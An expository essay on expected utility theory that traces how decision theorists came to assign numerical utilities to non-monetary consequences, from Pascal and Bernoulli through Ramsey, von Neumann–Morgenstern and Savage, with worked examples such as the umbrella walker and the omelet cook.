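# Valuing consequences that are not numbers and weighting them by probability

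## From money to described consequences

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when the results of a choice are uncertain. A person who follows it lists the possible outcomes of each available act, assigns each outcome a value, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the weighted values for each act. The best act has the highest total. The theory is part of decision theory. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) treats the field as a theory of belief and desire as much as of choice. The probabilities reflect what the agent believes and the values reflect what she wants, and the values are harder to put into numbers.

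A ticket that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, pays £50 on average. We can calculate this average because the prizes are numbers. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk may end up wet, dry but carrying an umbrella, or dry with nothing to carry. These consequences are not numbers, so she cannot multiply them by their probabilities.

The walker example comes from R. A. Briggs's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The walker's problem is made up of acts, states and consequences. An *act* is something the agent can choose to do, in this case taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. A *state* is a way the world might be, in this case rain or no rain, that the agent does not control and that helps determine what an act leads to. A *consequence* (many writers say "outcome") is what results from an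 act in a state, described in every respect the agent cares about.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered | dry, encumbered |
| Leave it at home | wet | dry, free |

Briggs treats acts, states and consequences as propositions, which are claims that are true or false. Each of these three sets must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of its propositions must be true. Every act must also be possible in every state. If rain made it impossible for the walker to leave the umbrella behind, the bottom left cell would describe a case that could not occur.

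The *utility* of a consequence is a number that measures its desirability, meaning how much the agent wants it to be the case. The *expected utility* of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible consequence o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent performs A. (Decision theorists disagree about what that supposition amounts to, but the main readings agree when the choice has no bearing on which state obtains, as with umbrellas and the weather.)

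Desirability in this sense covers anything that motivates the agent. Schwarz stresses in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that utility means neither pleasure nor welfare. A soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be getting what she most wants. A high utility also doesn't imply that the agent likes the prospect. Most people would give being hungry a higher utility than being dead, though they want neither.

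Changing one utility can reverse a decision. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers leaving home to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. She supposes that living on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 200, living on a storm-damaged one 20, and staying at home 100. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, the year at sea has an average utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so she should go. If the 20 were −20, the average would be 90 and she should stay at home, even though her beliefs about the boat haven't changed. The description "life on a boat, storm damage" doesn't determine which figure is right.

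### How value came apart from money

The first mathematicians of chance avoided this problem because they were pricing games. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters about how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop before the end. In his letter of 29 July, in Pascal and Fermat's *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (2009), Pascal considers a contest in which the first player to win three games takes the stakes, with 32 pistoles staked on each side. Suppose the leader has won two games and his opponent one. If the leader wins the next game, he collects all 64 pistoles. If he loses, the score is level and each man can take back his 32. So the leader is sure of 32, and each man is equally likely to get the other 32. The leader should take half of those, for a total of 48, and his opponent should get 16.

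The 48 is the average of 64 and 32, and Pascal then treats it like a prize. When the leader has two games and his opponent none, the next game brings him either 64 pistoles or the position worth 48, so his share is the average of 64 and 48, or 56. Pascal could value an unfinished contest as if it were a sum of money because every possible outcome is an amount of pistoles.

Eight years later, Arnauld and Nicole's *Logic or the Art of Thinking* (1662; English edition 1996), usually called the *Port-Royal Logic*, applied the same reasoning outside gambling. It criticises people who consider only the size of a benefit or harm and not how likely it is. One example is a princess who had heard that a falling ceiling had crushed some people and would not enter a house until someone had inspected it. Arnauld and Nicole explain the mistake with a game in which ten players each put in a crown and one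 takes the pot. Each player can win nine crowns and lose only one, but is nine times as likely to lose as to win, so the game is fair. They then apply the lesson to people who are terrified of thunder, although lightning kills at most one person in two million. They conclude that fear of a harm should be in proportion to its probability as well as its gravity.

In *The Emergence of Probability*, Hacking says these closing pages are the first to use the word "probability" for something measurable. Pascal may have written them, according to the biographical notice *Antoine Arnauld, Pierre Nicole*. Arnauld and Nicole offer no way to measure how bad it is to die, but their argument about lightning doesn't require one. It compares one kind of death with others that are roughly as grave, so only the probabilities matter. Hardly any violent death is rarer than death by lightning, so hardly any deserves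 less fear. Without a measure of gravity, Arnauld and Nicole could not have weighed a small chance of death against a large chance of a ruined harvest.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing risks by utility instead of money in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), first published in Latin in 1738. He rejects the assumption that a risk has the same value for everyone. In his example, a very poor man comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its average payout is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thinks the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Both can be right only if the worth of a prize depends on who receives it. The price of a thing is the same for everybody, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person judging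 it, and a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. Bernoulli therefore keeps the old procedure of averaging but applies it to utilities instead of gains.

Bernoulli also proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already has, which makes utility grow as the logarithm of wealth. He did not apply this law to the ticket in his example, but the calculation is short. The ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to an owner with 100 ducats of other wealth, and about 9,950 to an owner with a million. Under this law, an owner should sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats if their other wealth is below 40,500, and keep it if their wealth is above that.

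The paper was a response to a game devised by his cousin Nicolas, now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first throw, and it doubles with each further throw. The average payout is infinite, yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. On Bernoulli's law, the game is worth about six ducats to someone who owns a thousand. Another mathematician, Gabriel Cramer, had nearly the same idea in 1728, but one of the laws he tried made the value of wealth grow as its square root, which brings the fair price to just under three ducats. Even for money, then, the amounts do not determine the utilities. Someone has to choose a curve relating the two, and Bernoulli and Cramer chose different curves.

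Bernoulli's curve still takes money as its input, and he knew of cases it did not fit. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom will value that gain more than a poorer man who is free would. Bernoulli sets such cases aside as "exceedingly rare exceptions". They look less exceptional when we consider that the prisoner values the ducats because they will get him out of prison, just as the pauper values them because they will buy food and pay the rent. The logarithm summarises these consequences without representing them separately.

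The later theory starts from the prisoner's case. Lara Buchak notes in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility, that decision theorists began with monetary consequences and later broadened the subject. The statistician L. J. Savage gave the broad version its classic form. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he counts as a consequence "anything that may happen to the person", including money, life, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. He can break it straight into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet, and using the saucer gives the same omelet and a saucer to wash. If it is rotten, breaking it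 into the bowl wastes the five good eggs and leaves no omelet, while using the saucer gives a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash.

### Why a ranking is not enough

The cook can easily rank these consequences. The best is a six-egg omelet with nothing extra to wash, and the worst is the ruined omelet. But the ranking does not tell him what to do, because breaking the egg into the bowl can lead to either. He has to judge how much worse it is to lose five eggs than to wash a saucer, and weigh that against the chance that the egg is bad.

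Briggs makes the same point with numbers. The chance of rain is 0.6, and we compare two ways, U and U′, of assigning utilities to the walker's three consequences.

| | U | U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, encumbered | 5 | 4 |
| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 4.4 |

Taking the umbrella leads to the same consequence in either weather, so its expected utility is the utility of being dry and encumbered. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the first column and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 in the second. Although both columns rank the consequences in the same order, the walker should take the umbrella under the first and leave it under the second.

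The columns differ in where they place the middle consequence between the other two. In the first column, being dry and encumbered is halfway up from the worst to the best. In the second it is a third of the way up, since 4 is two of the six units from 2 to 8. Leaving the umbrella gives the walker a 0.4 chance of the best consequence and otherwise gives her the worst, so on average it takes her 0.4 of the way up. Her choice therefore depends only on how far up the middle consequence is, and she does better with the umbrella if it is more than 0.4 of the way and without it if it is less.

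In measurement theory, an *ordinal* scale is one on which only the order of the numbers means anything. Briggs's example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which talc scores 1 and topaz 8 because topaz scratches talc but not the reverse. Any other numbers in the same order would record the scratching just as well, so the scores don't show that topaz is eight times as hard as talc. Length, by contrast, has a natural zero, and only the choice of unit is arbitrary, so a rod twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

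On the usual view, utility falls between the two. It needs an *interval scale* (Briggs calls it a linear scale), on which the zero and the unit are arbitrary but ratios of differences are meaningful. Buchak's example is temperature. We convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The freezing point of water moves from 0 to 32, and the reading for a 20°C day is no longer twice that for a 10°C day (they become 68 and 50), but a day halfway between two others in warmth stays halfway between them.

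Multiplying every utility by a positive number x and adding a constant y cannot affect a decision. Because the probabilities of an act's possible consequences sum to 1, its expected utility changes from EU(A) to x·EU(A) + y. This happens to every act, so their ranking stays the same. For example, doubling the utilities in the walker's first column and adding 3 turns 10, 5 and 0 into 23, 13 and 3. Taking the umbrella then scores 13, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 23 = 11, which are the old scores of 5 and 4 doubled with 3 added. No such change can turn the first column into the second, because the step from wet to encumbered equals the step from encumbered to free in the first column but is half of it in the second. The two columns therefore describe people who want different things.

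A utility of 10 therefore does not make a consequence twice as desirable as a utility of 5, and a utility of 0 does not make it worthless. It also follows that a walker who says only that she would rather be free than encumbered, and encumbered than wet, has not said enough for anyone to advise her. Bernoulli could calculate utilities from a person's wealth, but no quantity of wetness would serve the same purpose. Present-day decision theorists mostly look to the agent's preferences, including those between uncertain prospects, which can be used to measure utility. For example, if being wet has utility 0 and being free has utility 1, whether she takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6 shows whether her utility for being encumbered is above or below 0.4.

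It is also not entirely clear whether utilities attach to things or to states of affairs. Although people speak of wanting things, such as tea or a larger flat, Schwarz points out that a person who wants tea wants to drink it, and would get no satisfaction from owning a cup locked in a safe. If utilities belong to states of affairs, somebody has to decide how much detail to include in describing them. Thoma calls her own table for the year at sea "hopelessly underspecified", because she would rate life on an undamaged boat quite differently depending on whether she had enough money. Buchak observes that, strictly, a complete description would have to cover the agent's entire world.

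Some consequences may have no numerical utility. According to Buchak, giving every consequence a real number as its utility implies that none is infinitely good or bad and that any two are comparable. Philosophers have challenged both claims. Briggs gives the example of an ascetic monk and a happy libertine. There may be no good answer to which life contains more good, yet anyone who assigns utilities to the two lives has to say which does and by how much.

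## Turning comparisons into numbers

At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists argued that people's choices are the only secure evidence of their utilities, and that choices show only how people rank their options. Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that if someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, any three utilities in that order fit her choices equally well. If these *ordinalists* were right, neither of Briggs's two columns could describe the walker better than the other, and there would be no fact about whether she should take the umbrella.

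In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to turn comparisons into numbers by using choices between uncertain prospects. These choices reveal how far apart consequences are in value, whereas choices between sure things, such as tea and coffee, reveal only their order. The mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea, and he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. Their version takes the probabilities as given, while Ramsey's derives both utilities and probabilities from the agent's preferences.

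### Ramsey's method

Ramsey's main interest was in belief. In *Truth and Probability* he asks how to measure the strength of a belief. He proposes that it is the extent to which the person is prepared to act on the belief, and not the strength of a feeling, since people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. The traditional test is to offer her bets and find the lowest odds she will accept. Ramsey thought this test sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a person the more money she already has, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change her opinion.

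He describes a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one of the roads is right. He sets off along it and sees someone half a mile away across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the shorter the detour he will make. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d to ask. If he walks over, he is sure of r − f(d). If he doesn't, he can expect pr + (1 − p)w, where p is his degree of belief that he is on the right road. At the longest detour he would accept, the two are equal, so

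p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

If reaching the right place is better than reaching the wrong one by 100 units, and the longest detour he would accept takes away 20, his degree of belief is 0.8. We can't use the formula without numbers for a tiring walk and a wrong destination, so Ramsey had to measure value before he could measure belief.

Ramsey first tries assuming that values add up, so that someone who prefers an hour's swimming to an hour's reading also prefers two hours' swimming to an hour of each. He admits that this is absurd, because a tired swimmer doesn't get the same thing from the second hour as from the first. His final theory therefore assigns value to whole possible worlds, meaning complete courses of events, which already include any effect that one hour has on the next. He imagines that we have the power of the Almighty, convince someone of it, and offer her choices between worlds.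 Her choices would rank all the worlds, but they would give no meaning to the claim that the difference in value between worlds α and β equals the difference between γ and δ.

To give it a meaning, Ramsey offers her worlds on conditions, such as "α if p is true, β if p is false". But she may care about the condition itself, whatever the prizes are, as she would if p were the claim that her sister will recover from an illness. Ramsey therefore needs a proposition she does not care about, which he calls *ethically neutral*. A simple proposition is ethically neutral for someone if any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are equally valuable to her. Schwarz's example is the claim that the number of stars is even. (The term does not refer to morality, since Ramsey uses "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or is averse to.)

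The next step is to find a neutral proposition that she believes to degree one half, without asking her how confident she is. Suppose she prefers α to β but is indifferent between these two gambles:

- α if p, β if not
- β if p, α if not

If she thought p more likely than not, she would want the better world to depend on p's being true, and if she thought it less likely she would want the reverse. Since she doesn't mind, she must believe p to degree one half. In symbols, with b for her degree of belief and u for value, her indifference means that

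b·u(α) + (1 − b)·u(β) = b·u(β) + (1 − b)·u(α)

Because u(α) and u(β) differ, this holds only if b = ½. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that the prizes in the first gamble are, strictly, "α and p" and "β and not-p". We can shorten them to α and β only because p is neutral, meaning that she does not care whether p is true.

With such a proposition in hand, Ramsey can define equal differences in value. The difference between α and β equals the difference between γ and δ if she is indifferent between

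- α if p, δ if not
- β if p, γ if not

If she swaps the second gamble for the first, she gains the difference in value between α and β if p is true, and loses the difference between γ and δ if p is false. She considers the two cases equally likely, so she is indifferent to the swap exactly when the gain equals the loss. Elliott (2017) sets out the algebra in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*. The common factor of one half cancels, leaving u(α) + u(δ) = u(β) + u(γ), which rearranges to u(α) − u(β) = u(γ) − u(δ).

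Equal differences are enough to build a scale. For the walker, we set the utility of being wet at 0 and of being dry and free at 1. Suppose she is indifferent between being dry and encumbered and the gamble "wet if the number of stars is even, free if it is odd". Then being encumbered has a utility of ½, as in the first of Briggs's columns. If she prefers the gamble, being encumbered has a lower utility, and we look for a consequence with a utility of ¼ by halving the interval from 0 to ½ in the same way. In Briggs's second column, being encumbered is a third of the way from wet to free. Successive halvings would place it between ¼ and ½, then between ¼ and ⅜, then between 5/16 and ⅜, and so on as closely as we like. The scale also extends beyond its starting points. If a consequence c has a utility of ½, and the walker is indifferent between "wet if even, e if odd" and "c if even, free if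 odd", then the consequence e has a utility of 1.5.

Utilities in turn give degrees of belief in propositions that are not neutral. If someone is indifferent between α for certain and the gamble "β if q, γ if not", her degree of belief in q is

(u(α) − u(γ)) / (u(β) − u(γ))

For example, suppose that being encumbered has a utility of ½ and the walker is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. Leaving it is the gamble "free if it stays dry, wet if it rains", so her degree of belief that it will stay dry must be (½ − 0)/(1 − 0), or one half.

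Ramsey lists eight axioms that preferences must satisfy for the procedure to work. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) traces the strategy to the mathematician Otto Hölder's theory of measurement. Some of the axioms make differences in value behave like differences between numbers. For instance, one implies that if a first difference is at least as great as a second, and the second is at least as great as a third, then the first is at least as great as the third. Others ensure there are enough worlds to fill the scale, including one midway in value between any two. Ramsey did not complete the proof. He thought doing so would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two".

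The procedure also has a philosophical difficulty. A world that settled everything would settle whether p is true, so nobody could offer it both on condition that p and on condition that not-p. Ramsey acknowledged in a footnote that the worlds must be left partly undefined. Elliott takes them to be propositions that are specific about everything except p. Bradley requires them to be specific only about what matters to the agent, which makes them consequences in the sense used here.

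Elliott doubts that ethically neutral propositions exist. Ramsey's definition of them depends on logical atomism, Wittgenstein's early theory that all propositions are built from simple ones that are independent of each other. Few philosophers now accept that theory. Bradley adds that no proposition can be neutral with respect to every prospect. For example, how a coin lands matters to someone who has been promised a holiday if it lands heads. Bradley therefore requires only that a neutral proposition make no difference to how much the person wants any other proposition to be true, leaving aside conditional promises like the holiday. Elliott proves new theorems in Ramsey's style that do not rely on neutral propositions.

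Ramsey's method also requires people to believe that we are almighty. Ramsey had complained that offering a bet may alter a person's opinions, but his own offers would alter them far more. In Schwarz's example, a person wants peace in Syria and also wants to be able to play the piano. If someone really offered her a choice between peace in Syria and a gamble with peace and piano-playing as its prizes, she could infer that she was about to get one or the other. Her choice in that situation may not reveal how she ranks the prospects now. Schwarz concludes that the preferences in these methods have to be her present ranking of the prospects, given her present beliefs and desires, and that her choices are only imperfect evidence of that ranking. Elliott reports a similar suggestion from Bradley, which is to ask her to choose *as if* the options were available while keeping her other beliefs fixed.

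### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid the search for a neutral proposition by using lotteries with stated probabilities. Their method is now called the standard gamble. We give the best consequence a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other consequence, we consider a gamble that yields the best consequence with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of the consequence is the value of p at which the agent would be indifferent between the gamble and having that consequence for certain.

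Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you can choose between Bangkok and a lottery that gives you either Cardiff or Amsterdam. If a small chance of Cardiff makes the lottery as good as Bangkok to you, you don't think Bangkok is much better than Amsterdam. If you are indifferent only when the chance of Cardiff reaches ¾, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The numbers for the two end points are arbitrary, as on any interval scale.

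The first two consequences we choose need not be the best and worst. Suppose you hear of a fourth place, better than Cardiff, and are indifferent between Cardiff and an even chance of the new place or Amsterdam. The new place then has a utility of 2, because 2 and Amsterdam's 0 average to Cardiff's 1. If you are indifferent between Amsterdam and an even chance of Cardiff or some fifth place, the fifth place has a utility of −1, because 1 and −1 average to 0.

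Two people may give the same answers and still differ greatly in how strongly they feel. Steele and Stefánsson observe that Cardiff may be a dream come true for one person and the least bad option for another, though both are indifferent at a chance of ¾. The method compares one person's consequences with each other, so without further assumptions it can't show whether you or I would get more from a week in Cardiff.

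It also assumes that the agent's degrees of belief match the stated chances and that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces the second assumption with conditions on her preferences.

### The four axioms and the proof

The notation {pA, (1 − p)C} means a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A and C may be consequences or further lotteries. The axioms concern one agent's preferences over all the lotteries we can make from a finite set of consequences.

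| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, she prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. |
| Continuity | If she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some p at which she is indifferent between B and {pA, (1 − p)C}. |
| Independence | Take any C and any p above 0. If she prefers A to B, she prefers {pA, (1 − p)C} to {pB, (1 − p)C}. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between the two lotteries. |

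The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A traveller might prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she holds a ticket to Amsterdam, she will swap it for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay a small sum to get the Amsterdam ticket back. Each trade follows her preferences, but she ends up with her original ticket and less money. The argument for independence is that C is equally likely in both lotteries, so the choice between them should depend only on the part that differs.

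The proof shows that an agent who satisfies the axioms treats every lottery as if it were a gamble between the best consequence and the worst. Completeness and transitivity put the consequences in order, so a finite set of them has a best and a worst. We can assume she prefers the best to the worst, since otherwise she is indifferent between all lotteries and any constant function represents her preferences.

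Continuity ensures that the standard gamble has an answer for each consequence o, a chance u(o) of the best consequence, with the worst as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as o. There is only one such chance because she always prefers a higher chance of the best to a lower one, which follows from the first half of independence. For example, gambles with 0.7 and 0.4 chances of the best share a 0.4 chance of the best and a 0.3 chance of the worst. They differ only in the remaining 0.3, which brings the best in the first gamble and the worst in the second, so she prefers the first.

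Now take any lottery that yields consequences o₁, o₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. By the second half of independence, she is indifferent between this lottery and one that replaces o₁ with its equivalent gamble between best and worst. Replacing o₂ and each of the others in turn also leaves her indifferent. By transitivity, she is therefore indifferent between the original lottery and the final one, in which every prize is a gamble between best and worst.

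The final lottery has two stages but only two possible results. She reaches the gamble for o₁ with probability p₁ and then gets the best with probability u(o₁), which contributes p₁u(o₁) to her overall chance of the best. Adding the contributions gives

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

This overall chance of the best outcome is the expected utility of the original lottery. She prefers whichever of two lotteries has the higher overall chance of the best outcome, again by the first half of independence, so she prefers the one with the higher expected utility. The utilities are on an interval scale because once we choose numbers for the best and worst outcomes, the chances determine all the others.

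Treating the two-stage lottery as a single chance of the best requires an assumption beyond the four axioms. An agent who enjoyed suspense might prefer two draws to one even if the overall chances were the same. Schwarz therefore lists the "reduction of compound lotteries" as a fifth condition. Others build it into the definition of a lottery. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) does this in a proof of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference. It defines a mixture of two lotteries by averaging their probabilities for each consequence, weighted by the chance of each lottery. Under this definition, a 0.6 chance of the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a 0.4 chance of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is the same lottery as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so an agent cannot prefer one to the other.

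The computer verifies that the conclusion follows from the axioms as written, but the axioms still need careful wording. When the agent ranks three lotteries, Li's continuity axiom requires some mixtures of the top and bottom ones to be better than the middle one and others to be worse, rather than requiring a mixture exactly as good as the middle one. As worded, this applies even when the middle lottery is exactly as good as the top one. Some mixture of top and bottom would then have to be better than the top itself, which independence rules out. Taken literally, these axioms fit only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries. Schwarz avoids the conflict by applying continuity only when the agent strictly prefers the top to the middle and the middle to the bottom.

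### The omelet

Savage's cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Savage describes the six consequences in words and assigns them no utilities. Suppose the cook's answers to standard gambles give the utilities in brackets.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (1) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
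| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (0.95) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (0.80) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (0.78) | five-egg omelet (0.85) |

The 0.95 means that he is indifferent between a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash and a gamble with a 95% chance of the same omelet without the washing up and a 5% chance of no omelet. The other figures are read the same way. Having the saucer to wash also takes 0.05 off the value of a five-egg omelet, and knowing that he has wasted a good egg takes off 0.07.

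Let g be the probability that the sixth egg is good. The expected utilities are

- bowl: g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0 = g
- saucer: g × 0.95 + (1 − g) × 0.80 = 0.80 + 0.15g
- throw away: g × 0.78 + (1 − g) × 0.85 = 0.85 − 0.07g

Throwing the egg away is better than using the saucer when 0.85 − 0.07g is greater than 0.80 + 0.15g, that is, when g is below 0.05/0.22, or about 0.23. Breaking the egg into the bowl is better than using the saucer when g is greater than 0.80 + 0.15g, that is, when g is above 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. The cook should therefore throw the egg away if its chance of being good is below about 0.23, use the saucer if the chance is between about 0.23 and 0.94, and break the egg into the bowl if the chance is higher.

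The thresholds depend on how much he stands to gain or lose in each state. If the egg is good, using the bowl saves him from washing a saucer, which is worth 0.05. If it is rotten, using the bowl loses him a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, which is worth 0.80. The possible loss is sixteen times the possible gain, so to choose the bowl he needs odds of better than sixteen to one that the egg is good.

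If the egg has a 0.9 chance of being good, the saucer has an expected utility of 0.935 and the bowl 0.9. By the proof, the cook values using the saucer exactly as much as a 93.5% chance of a perfect six-egg omelet and a 6.5% chance of a ruined one. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives him a 90% chance of the perfect omelet and a 10% chance of the ruined one. He can therefore choose by comparing two chances of the same omelet instead of comparing the described consequences.

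As with the walker, the ranking alone does not determine the best choice. A second cook, for whom having a saucer to wash lowers a consequence's value by only 0.01, ranks the six consequences in the same order, but he should use the saucer whenever the chance that the egg is good is between about 0.05 and 0.99. We could distinguish the two cooks by asking them a single question about a gamble.

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern covers lotteries with stated chances, but nobody has told the cook the probability that the egg is good. He has to rely on his own opinion, so he needs a theory like Ramsey's. If he is indifferent between breaking the egg into the bowl and having a five-egg omelet for certain, his degree of belief that the egg is good must be 0.85. Savage later proved a similar theorem from different axioms, and it became much better known than Ramsey's. It derives a unique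 set of probabilities and an interval scale of utility from preferences over acts. Steele and Stefánsson explain that the agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that no one could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

After proving his theorem, Savage remarks that we no longer need to consider that consequences may be of all sorts, because a consequence's utility describes it adequately in nearly every context. From then on, unless he indicates otherwise, the letters in his formulas represent numbers that measure utility instead of the consequences themselves.

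### Is the rule true by definition?

Both methods calculate utilities by assuming that the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. An ordinalist could object that we have used the weighting rule to produce the numbers that make it true. If "utility" just means the number that a standard gamble yields, the rule looks like a definition, and a definition can't guide anyone's choices.

Part of the reply is that all measurement relies on some theory of the thing measured. Ramsey compares belief with electric current. Physicists measured the current in a wire by how far it deflected a magnetic needle, when they could only guess at what a current was. He considered his psychological theory a useful approximation, like Newtonian mechanics, though not strictly true, and thought it especially useful for the self-conscious and professional parts of life. Bradley defends Ramsey by arguing that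 he used his theory of action to measure belief and was not trying to justify the theory. But Bradley concedes that this weakens Ramsey's argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because the argument depends on a weighting rule that Ramsey never defends.

This makes the procedure legitimate, but the rule would still have no content if every possible pattern of preferences satisfied it. Schwarz replies that some preferences cannot be measured this way. For example, someone might rank a consequence between two others yet prefer it to *every* lottery between them, however high the chance of the better one. Her preferences violate continuity, so the standard gamble cannot assign a utility to that consequence.

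The cook could also answer every standard-gamble question and still have preferences that don't fit the rule, so the rule is not true by definition. Four questions fix all his utilities, since the best and worst consequences are set at 1 and 0 by convention. The rule then applies to countless gambles he hasn't been asked about. For example, a coin toss might give him a six-egg omelet on heads and a five-egg omelet on tails, with a saucer to wash either way. Its expected utility is 0.875, so under the rule he should prefer it to a certain five-egg omelet with nothing to wash, which has a utility of 0.85. He may well refuse the toss. If he does, and keeps to his earlier answers, no assignment of utilities to the six consequences will fit all his preferences. He must then have violated at least one axiom or treated a two-stage gamble differently from a single draw with the same chances.

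Schwarz sets out the argument for expected utility in three steps. First, rational preferences satisfy the axioms. Second, by the theorem, preferences that satisfy the axioms rank lotteries by the expectation of some function. Third, that function is the agent's utility. It follows that a rational agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. If we define utility as whatever function the theorem produces, only the third step becomes true by definition, and the case for the rule depends entirely on whether a rational person must satisfy the axioms. If utility is instead something in her mind that exists before any gambles, the third step needs its own defence.

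It is hard to believe that rationality requires all of the axioms. Ramsey's procedure requires a neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree exactly one half, and a consequence exactly midway between any two others. Schwarz points out that nobody is irrational for lacking these, and he says the same of some of Savage's axioms. These conditions serve to make measurement possible. Completeness is doubtful too, since many philosophers think we can be rational without having an opinion on every comparison.

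There is a stronger case that rationality requires independence, and the weighting rule depends on it most directly. Independence lets us replace one consequence with an equivalent gamble while ignoring everything else that might have happened. Yet many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and they do not seem irrational. Anyone who defends the rule has to argue that these people are making a mistake or that we have misdescribed their options.

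## How much a description must contain

We need a standard for describing an option well before we can say that someone has misdescribed it. Savage gives one for states. He calls whatever the person is concerned about *the world*, and defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

States need enough detail to determine what every act leads to. Savage imagines a cook who doesn't know whether an egg is rotten, or whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. The cook must distinguish four states, one for each combination of answers to these two questions.

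Savage defines a consequence broadly, as anything that may happen to the person, which leaves open how much a description of one must include. Thoma reports a test that the philosopher James Joyce proposed in 1999. A consequence is underdescribed if the agent would strictly prefer it with some added circumstance to the same consequence without that circumstance. Thoma's description of life on an undamaged boat fails because it leaves out money. Once a description passes, how much the agent wants the consequence cannot depend on the state in which it occurs or the act that brought it about.

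### Why the weather belongs in the description

Suppose a walker can fill her flask with lemonade or hot chocolate, and the day may turn out hot or cold. If we describe the consequences as "I drink lemonade" and "I drink hot chocolate", each act has the same consequence whatever the weather. Its expected utility is then the utility of that drink, so the forecast cannot affect her choice. If lemonade has the higher utility, she should take it even when the day is certain to be cold.

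Joyce's test locates the mistake. She would rather drink lemonade in hot weather than in cold, so the description has to mention the weather. Suppose her utilities are these:

| | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Take lemonade | lemonade in hot weather (10) | lemonade in cold weather (2) |
| Take hot chocolate | hot chocolate in hot weather (3) | hot chocolate in cold weather (8) |

If h is the probability of a hot day, lemonade has an expected utility of 2 + 8h and hot chocolate 8 − 5h. She should take lemonade when h is above 6/13, or about 0.46, and hot chocolate when it is below.

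Savage's theory requires a consequence to be worth the same in every state. Two of his postulates express this, and Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, state them compactly:

- *Monotonicity*: if she prefers one consequence to another, she also prefers to get it in any particular event that matters to her choices, whatever she gets otherwise.
- *Independence of beliefs from tastes*: which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

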